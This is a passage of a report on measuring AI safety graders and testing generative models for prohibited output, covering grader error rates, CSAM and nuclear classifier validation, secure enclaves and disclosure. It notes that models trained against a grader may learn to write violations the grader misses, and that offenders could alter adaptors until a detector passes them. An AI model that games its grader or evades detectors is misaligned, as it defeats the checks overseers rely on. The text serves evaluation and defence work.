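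The graders' average accuracy was between 53% and 57% (the study gives both figures), when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the replies. HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests, but 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the score at which a grader flags a reply would not have solved the problem, since one grader's AUROC on the Llama replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

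These figures describe difficult cases, because people rated only replies that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which any grader should recognise, so the four graders would almost certainly have scored much higher on a normal mixture of replies. The number of violations the StrongREJECT grader missed is also unknown, because nobody looked at the replies it did not flag.

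By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. The printed percentages for the two groups are swapped, but the study also reports that the number of replies fell as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts. The human ratings measured willingness to help, not whether the information was correct, so the share of flagged replies that would actually have helped someone was probably even lower.

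False alarms make persistent attacks look more successful than they are, because every extra attempt gives the grader another chance to flag a reply wrongly. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. Where the law permits, having a reviewer check the first flag would be better for prohibited content, because waiting for more flags creates more of that content.

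Using several graders helps less than one might expect. In the same study, almost all the graders sometimes agreed on the wrong judgment. When all the other graders had misjudged a reply, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. They had presumably learned from similar examples and so made the same mistakes.

Other studies show that graders can be too strict or too lenient. *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that take spoken requests, compared a language-model grader with people on 500 replies. The grader raised 43 false alarms and missed three violations. In every false alarm, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, so the grader was penalising the kind of reply that safe-completion training encourages. In *UDHRBench*, by contrast, one grader's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to one. Rewording the instructions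 raised the ratio to 20 to one, and adding examples lowered it to about five to one.

A grader can also become less accurate when the outputs change. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a Claude model to grade assistants that handled office and medical tasks, first without memory of earlier work and then with it. A human annotator checked 855 replies of each kind. The table gives the grader's sensitivity and specificity in that study and in *SARSteer*.

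| Study and type of output | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer*, replies to spoken requests | 98.4% | 86.3% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 98.9% | 83.5% |

The grader flagged 33.6% of the replies written with memory, while the annotator found violations in 20.7%. Correcting the flagged rate with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on replies written without memory would have given 32%, hardly better than no correction. A tester who measures a grader's accuracy on one model and uses it to correct the results for the next could make the same mistake without noticing.

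Lee and colleagues argue that the formula still works when the share of violations changes, which is an advantage over prediction-powered inference. This is true only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler tested that assumption by using language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, this value for one grader was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse.

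Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It had no human labels to compare the models' grades with, so its evidence is mostly how often grades from the same model or different models conflicted. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety graders on 35,508 Chinese replies and found that none was best on every measure. The researchers excluded 625 of one grader's results because they could not interpret them as either safe or unsafe, which could inflate its scores if these were mostly difficult cases.

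Image graders disagree too. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their differences by discussion. The Stable Diffusion filter matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. Even the best of these was wrong on about one image in nine. If only 1% of outputs were violations and many of the errors were false alarms, the false alarms would far outnumber the real violations.

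*No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four image graders on 1.5 million real photographs. All four passed 93.9% of them, and at least one flagged the other 6.1%. The paper reports that the graders agreed much more closely on photographs than on synthetic images, but they agreed mainly because most photographs are obviously harmless. Individual graders flagged between 0.94% and 3.38% of the photographs. These figures imply that more than nine in ten of the flagged photographs were flagged by only one grader.

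### Validating a grader on material its developers cannot hold

A CSAM classifier needs testing on CSAM, which most developers cannot legally possess. Kale and colleagues point out that no public benchmark exists for such classifiers. But reporting hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation can lawfully hold the material and give other organisations limited, secure access to it for building detection tools. A developer could send its classifier to a hotline, whose staff would run it on their own computers and return only the number of images it flagged and missed.

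*Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in Poland. Experts at NASK-Dyżurnet, a public agency that handles illegal material every day, collected and labelled the images used to build the classifiers. Because the material is so sensitive, the researchers could show readers only the classifiers' false alarms on neutral pictures and adult pornography. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the abuse images that the classifiers mistakenly passed.

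Specificity is easier for outsiders to check because the test requires only lawful pictures. The tester should choose pictures that a classifier is likely to confuse with CSAM, such as children on a beach, children's medical images and adults who look young. A classifier that passes 99.9% of landscapes could still flag a large share of these pictures.

A tester who knows the specificity but not the sensitivity can still estimate a range for the violation rate. In the earlier example, with 3% of outputs flagged and a specificity of 0.98, a sensitivity between 0.5 and 1 would put the estimated violation rate between about 1.0% and 2.1%. That range may be narrow enough to decide whether a model needs more work. Knowing only the specificity is less helpful when a run produces no flags, because a classifier that catches very little CSAM would also flag nothing.

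Sensitivity measured at a hotline may not apply to a new image model, because the model's images may look different from the photographs and older generators' output in the hotline's collection. According to Kale and colleagues, companies may in some cases train classifiers on embeddings (numerical summaries) of CSAM already found on their platforms, but these have the same limitation. A safety protocol by AISI and Thorn (2025) lists reliable detection of CSAM in model outputs as an unresolved technical problem.

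Once the British defence is in operation, an authorised tester could measure sensitivity directly by generating images with the new model, running the classifier on them and having trained reviewers label a sample. Other developers could then use these figures with the correction formula, at least for models whose images look similar. The images would need to come from several models, since figures from only one could mislead in the way Fiedler describes.

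### Using one classifier as both safeguard and grader

Many products run a classifier on each output and block anything it flags. If the tester uses the same classifier to grade what gets through, the test will find no violations, however many there are.

Suppose a model produces 200 violations in 10,000 attempts, and the product's filter catches 90% of them. The other 20 get through, so the product's true violation rate is 0.2%. If the same classifier also grades the outputs, it will pass those 20 again and report a rate of zero. A different grader with the same sensitivity would find about 18 of them if its errors were independent of the filter's. If the two classifiers had similar training data, it might find far fewer.

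Setting the grader to flag at a lower score than the filter can reveal borderline violations, but not those to which the classifier gives a clearly safe score. A tester with access to the product's components can also switch off the filter and grade everything the model produces. This measures the model's own violation rate, though the tester still needs another grader or human reviewers to find out what the filter misses.

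The same problem arises when a developer uses a grader to train the model. If the model is rewarded for replies that the grader marks as safe, it may learn to avoid violations or to write violations that the grader misses. Either would improve its score from that grader. The developer therefore needs to reserve at least one grader that has not been used in training or in the product and, wherever the law allows, have people check a sample of the outputs it passes.

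## Controlling who runs the test, holds the material and learns the results

Even with an accurate grader, someone must decide who runs the test, who holds the model and any prohibited content, and who learns the results. One organisation could do all three, but it might lack the expertise or legal permission, and outsiders might not trust its account of its own product.

### Who runs the test

The table compares four arrangements and what each party would normally see.

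| Arrangement | What the developer or researcher sees | What the other party sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted team inside the developer | Prompts, outputs and results | Only what the developer publishes | The developer judges its own product |
| Outside specialist body | Results, and often examples of failures | Prompts and outputs | Expertise does not bring legal permission |
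| Government institute | A report, perhaps without secret details | Prompts, outputs and whatever versions of the model it receives | Access may depend on the developer's agreement |
| Split arrangement | Its own method or model, and the agreed results | The restricted material, and the agreed results | Neither party can check the whole test |

A restricted in-house team keeps the material within one company. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that information about suspected child abuse by users stays inside the company, where only trained experts on the responsible teams can see it. The same structure would suit a lawful safety test. The team could start fixing a fault as soon as it found one, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of the results.

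Outside specialists can recognise problems that a developer's staff would miss. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work with experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, who helped the company examine Claude's replies to difficult prompts. Their findings influence its policies, training and detection systems. These specialists can test anything that is lawful to generate, but expertise in child safety does not entitle anyone to create CSAM. The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery* describes the Internet Watch Foundation as one of the few organisations authorised to search for CSAM proactively, but even the foundation needs the new British defence before it can generate any.

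Some developers have looked to the police for that permission. Stability AI, which develops image models, pledges in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to assess models before hosting them on its own platforms, working "where possible" with law-enforcement agencies so that the tests are legal and safe. This may not always be possible, because an agency's power to hold seized material does not necessarily let it generate more.

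Government institutes may have expertise and access to secrets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its systems at several stages of development. An institute that tests an early version can report a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it. However, the collaboration was voluntary, so either side could have ended it.

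### Keeping the material away from the researchers

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their detector on 126 CSAM adaptors without possessing them. The adaptors stayed with authorised organisations, which the researchers do not name. They say they accessed the adaptors through these organisations but never handled the CSAM used to train them or trained an adaptor on CSAM themselves.

The paper withholds the details of this exchange, but in a split test of this kind, the researchers could develop their detection software on lawful adaptors and send the finished version to the organisation that holds the illegal ones. Its staff would run the software on their own machines and report how many adaptors it flagged and how many it missed. The researchers would never receive a file that could produce CSAM, and the organisation would not need to know how to design a detector.

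The holder must also decide whether to let the trained classifier leave its premises. The classifier contains no pictures, but an offender who obtained a copy could keep altering an adaptor until the classifier passed it. A hosting platform could avoid this risk by sending adaptors to a central service and receiving only verdicts, though the service would then have to examine every new upload.

Splitting the work makes mistakes harder to find. If the detector gives an odd result, the researchers cannot open the adaptor to see why, and they have to rely on the holder's judgement that it was specialised for CSAM. Security can also limit the test, and was one reason the researchers used so few noise arrays on the FLUX model.

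Outsiders can repeat only the part of the study that used lawful adaptors. They would need to train new adaptors from the published settings, because the researchers planned to delete their own adaptors and adult pictures when they published. The researchers had screened the pictures for CSAM with Thorn's software but could not rule out that some showed adults who had never consented. Another group training new adaptors would face the same problem with consent.

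### Keeping nuclear secrets away from the developer

In the nuclear case, the restricted material was knowledge. Anthropic could build a classifier to detect users who wanted help with nuclear weapons, but it did not know all the signs to look for, some of which are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, knew far more but could not freely share that knowledge with a company.

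NNSA staff began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). This let them judge Claude's answers using classified knowledge without revealing it to Anthropic. The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that they could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes what happened after about a year of these tests:

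1. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
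4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two organisations repeated the process.

Because the prompts were synthetic, NNSA did not have to reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not have to show real users' conversations to a national security agency.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Anthropic does not say how many prompts of each kind it used. But the 3.8% of labels that were wrong were all missed harmful prompts, and the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so these must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8% divided by 5.2%). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. On a test of 300, that would be about 220 harmful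 prompts and 80 benign ones.

These samples are too small to support strong claims. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 91% to 97%, and a classifier that flags none of 80 benign prompts could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 4%. Harmful nuclear conversations are rare, so even with a much lower false alarm rate, most flags could be wrong, as with the screening of adaptors.

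Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. When Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic, however, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no error rates.

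Both the classifier and the test prompts drew on information that NNSA was willing to share. If some danger was too secret to include, the classifier would not have learned to recognise it and the test would not have revealed the omission. NNSA could check this by writing classified prompts, running the classifier on them in its own secure environment and telling Anthropic only the score, but Anthropic does not report such a test. It also gives no results from the original red teaming, so the public knows how well the classifier did on synthetic prompts but not how much useful weapons knowledge Claude had.

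### Secure enclaves

A classified test on NNSA's machines would require Anthropic to hand over its classifier, and many developers would be even more reluctant to hand over a whole model. A secure enclave is meant to let two parties run a test without revealing the model or the test questions to each other. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it.

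A test in an enclave would have five steps:

1. The developer encrypts its model, and the tester encrypts its prompts and grader.
2. Both parties inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may return.
3. The enclave loads the program, and the processor calculates the program's cryptographic hash and signs it with a key that only the processor holds.
4. Each party checks that the hash matches the program it approved, then releases its decryption key to the enclave.
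5. The enclave runs the test, returns the agreed result, such as the number of violations, and erases everything else.

Without the signed hash, the owner of the computer could replace the approved program with one that copied the model or the prompts.

The total number of violations can still reveal which prompts work if the tester can repeat the test on different subsets of the prompts. Suppose the enclave returns a count of 12 violations on 500 prompts, and the tester then runs the first 499 again with the same settings and gets 11. If the model's output is not random, the tester has learned that the last prompt produced a violation. The parties should therefore fix the prompt set in advance and limit the number of runs.

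Both sides also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves. Nobody can look at an unexpected output, so if the grader mistakes safety advice for weapons instructions, the tester will see only a higher violation rate. The tester should therefore measure the grader's accuracy on similar outputs before using it in an enclave.

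An enclave suits nuclear questions better than CSAM, because it can keep a secret but cannot make an illegal image lawful.

### Running the test from day to day

The British government plans to attach strict conditions to any testing it authorises under section 111. AISI is to help the Home Office design them after consulting industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics. The conditions should stop material from leaking, set clear limits on the tests and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

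The machines should be isolated, as described for automated grading, and should log every time a file is opened, copied or deleted, so that the tester can account for each output. Suppose a test creates 10,000 outputs. If the system deletes 9,750 without anyone viewing them, reviewers examine and then delete 240, and the tester preserves 10 for a report to the authorities, all 10,000 are accounted for. If the log accounts for only 9,999, someone has to find the missing one. The log should identify prompts by number, because a list of prompts that produced prohibited content would be useful to an offender.

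Before the test, the tester should calculate a cryptographic hash of the prompt file and give it to an independent auditor. The auditor can then detect whether anyone removed inconvenient prompts after seeing the results, because changing even one character changes the hash. The file should include a long random number, since an outsider could otherwise guess a short list of prompts and check the guess against the hash.

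A developer whose servers receive the prompts can see them even if they are sealed. The developer could record them and train its next model to refuse them, which would improve the model's score without making it much safer. For a closed model, the tester needs either an agreement that the developer will not keep the prompts or a new set of prompts for each test. A tester who has the model's weights can run the test without involving the developer.

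Different materials need different deletion dates. Most outputs can be deleted immediately, but a US platform that reports CSAM must preserve it for a year. The tester should keep the software, settings and numerical results for much longer, so that others can check the calculations after the outputs are deleted. Someone also has to confirm that the system deleted backup copies, which are easy to forget.

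Testers also need to plan for reports to the authorities. OpenAI bans every user who tries to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It reports requests as well as images, so an outside tester using an ordinary account would look like an offender. Agreeing on the test with the developer beforehand could prevent a mistaken ban, but it would not make an illegal request lawful.

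When a test produces CSAM that someone must report, the report should say that a model generated it during a test. Otherwise investigators might search for the child depicted. Koltermann notes that realistic generated images already waste investigators' time this way. OpenAI has supported New York's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection to companies that report responsibly and work to detect such material.

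### Limiting what reviewers see

Mai and colleagues say that a legal exemption for testing leaves some problems partly unresolved, including researchers' exposure to harmful content. They also say that concern for researchers' welfare is one reason so few people study this field.

The studies of red-teamers and moderators described earlier give good reason to limit exposure, but they do not establish how many images a person can safely view in a day, so any daily limit based on them would be a matter of judgement.

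A tester can calculate how much viewing the test requires. Suppose reviewers need to label 100 violations to measure a grader's sensitivity, and two people label each one. In a team of five, each reviewer would see 40. If the grader caught 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 83% to 94%. With only 50 violations and the same detection rate, each reviewer would see 20, and the interval would run from about 79% to 96%. For many purposes, halving the exposure would justify the extra uncertainty.

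Software can make each viewing less intense by showing images small, blurred or in black and white, and by muting videos. Reviewers can then reveal more only when they need to. A blurred image may be enough to recognise nudity but not to decide whether the person is 17 or 19.

Limiting what testers view does not relieve the strain of writing prompts as an abuser would. Test teams could divide the writing among several people, let them refuse particular subjects without giving a reason, or use a language model to write variations once an expert has set the aims. Methods that examine a model's internals would avoid the exposure altogether.

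### What the AISI and Thorn protocol asks for

A well-run test has little value if nobody acts on the result. In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a safety protocol for preventing AI-generated CSAM. AISI presents it as a companion to the new testing power, with guidance on how companies should respond to test results and manage risks that testing does not cover.

Under the protocol, developers should design their models so that people cannot easily prompt or adapt them to produce CSAM. Hosting platforms and other intermediaries should look for misuse, control access to models and have a process for responding to problems they find. According to Thorn, the protocol's scope runs from training a model to moderating its use.

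The protocol builds on *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, which Thorn first published with the organisation All Tech Is Human in 2024. The guidance discussed filtering training data, changing a model's weights to remove a concept, and measuring a model's capability from its internal activity without prompting it. Suriyakumar and colleagues, three of whom work at Thorn, describe Gaussian probing as an answer to the last suggestion.

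Hosting platforms probably have the most to change. CivitAI has altered the model behind its own image-making tool to prevent it from producing CSAM, but according to Suriyakumar and colleagues it relies on reports from users and outside organisations to find harmful models uploaded by others. By then, people may have downloaded the files. In a brochure for its services, Thorn advises platforms to set safety requirements and check that each model meets them before hosting it. These checks would have to avoid creating CSAM, and the tests of Gaussian probing suggest that false alarms would make them expensive.

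The protocol is voluntary. Its formal title is *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention* (AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse), and Narayan (2026) calls it guidance in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a question in the UK Parliament. Like the Internet Watch Foundation, the British children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be mandatory, The Decoder reports.

Thorn hopes that technical standards will let independent auditors check companies' practices. Audits could make a voluntary protocol more effective, because customers and investors could ask to see them. But a standard needs measurable requirements. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has a process for removing models, but will struggle to confirm that its classifier detects CSAM.

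### What to publish and what to withhold

An evaluator has to publish enough for others to judge the result, but nothing that helps anyone obtain the content. The table lists suggested recipients for each part of the evidence.

| Information | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, number of attempts and confidence interval | The public | Shows how strong the evidence is |
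| The grader's sensitivity and specificity | The public | Lets others correct the violation rate |
| Method, model version and active safeguards | The public | Shows what the result applies to |
| Prompts that produced prohibited content | The developer and approved testers | Others could reuse them |
| Ways to evade a detector | The detector's operators | Offenders could use them before a repair |
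| Names and sources of illegal models | Police, and platforms that can remove the files | Others could find and download them |
| Prohibited outputs | Nobody outside the test, unless the law requires a report | The material itself causes harm |

Suppose a tester sends 5,000 different weapons requests once each to a closed model. The grader flags two replies, reviewers confirm both as violations, and earlier work has shown that the grader catches 90% of violations. The tester could report a violation rate of about 0.04%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005% to 0.16% after allowing for the grader's misses, without showing readers any of the prompts or replies.

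Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly published their method, sample sizes and error rates, but almost nothing about the CSAM adaptors themselves. A trusted reviewer with access to the adaptors could check whether several had the same maker and publish only the answer.

Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the study of filtered training data, thinks companies publish far too little. According to Koltermann, she complains that many of them publicly support child-safety recommendations without revealing which measures they have adopted or how well they work. She wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic adversaries, share the results and look for unwanted side effects. Stability AI, for example, promises in its principles to include a child-safety section in its model cards, the public documents that describe its models, but does not specify any figures that the section must contain.

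Companies can reply that offenders read these documents too. Mai and colleagues take this risk seriously because publishing a detector, or even the signal it uses, could help people evade it. They distinguish research that documents what offenders already do, which adds little to offenders' knowledge, from research that invents new attacks, which may give offenders new abilities.

By that standard, Creţu's request is mostly safe to meet. A company that filters its training data could publish the share of children's pictures the filter finds, the share of other pictures it wrongly removes and the number of prompts needed to produce a lawful stand-in. Creţu and her colleagues published all three for their own models. An offender learns from these figures that the filter is weak, but could have discovered this with about a dozen prompts. Parents, regulators and other developers learn not to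 rely on it.

The risk is greater when results compare named models. Mai and colleagues note that offenders appear to concentrate on a few favoured models and tools. A table of CSAM capability could direct them to the models that produce it best. A developer can repair a closed model before publishing its result, but can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A tester might therefore publish the overall findings but give the ranking only to hosting platforms, regulators and police. The public would then know less about particular developers, which is a loss, so the tester should at least tell each developer its own result.

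Researchers can also ask others to check a paper before publication. Mai and colleagues sent a draft to specialists in policy and law enforcement, made changes in response, and described offenders' techniques only if they were already public. OpenAI similarly describes in general terms some patterns of abuse that it has seen and blocked on its products, so that other companies can look for them.

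### Why ordinary vulnerability disclosure fits badly

Computer security has an established way of handling dangerous findings. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the company responsible, waits for it to release a fix and then publishes. If several companies are affected, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States can help coordinate the response.

Mai and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work well for CSAM and NCII. The misuse of generative AI has no equivalent coordinating organisation, and the procedure depends on the recipient of the report wanting to fix the problem. The operator of a nudification service makes money from the capability the researcher has found, so a warning would only help the operator avoid detection.

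Developers may also struggle to verify a report. Security teams confirm ordinary software flaws by reproducing them, but a team that tested a report this way by generating CSAM would commit the offence it was investigating. Even a developer that accepts the report may be unable to repair copies of the model that other people have downloaded. Mai and colleagues leave open who should receive such reports, and whether researchers should release detectors publicly or only to approved organisations.

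Because organisations may already be starting to use Gaussian probing with Thorn, Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a way to evade the method to email them before publishing. The report should include working code that demonstrates the weakness, and explain how the person found it, what its immediate effect is, whether a repair exists and when the person intends to publish. The team promises to respond promptly and help develop a repair, and encourages publication once all current users have installed it.

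This avoids a main difficulty, because the platforms that use the detector want it to work. But the channel has no fixed deadline. Security researchers often allow 90 days before they publish, which puts pressure on a slow company. Here, a single platform that failed to update its software could delay publication indefinitely, and an offender might find the same weakness in the meantime. A deadline with a short extension for serious cases would be fairer to the researcher and would probably lead to faster repairs.

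The demonstration will usually have to use lawful material as well. An independent researcher cannot hold CSAM adaptors, so the code might show that an altered adult-content adaptor gets past a detector trained to find adult content. Staff at an authorised organisation would then have to test whether the same alteration hides a CSAM adaptor, both before and after the repair.
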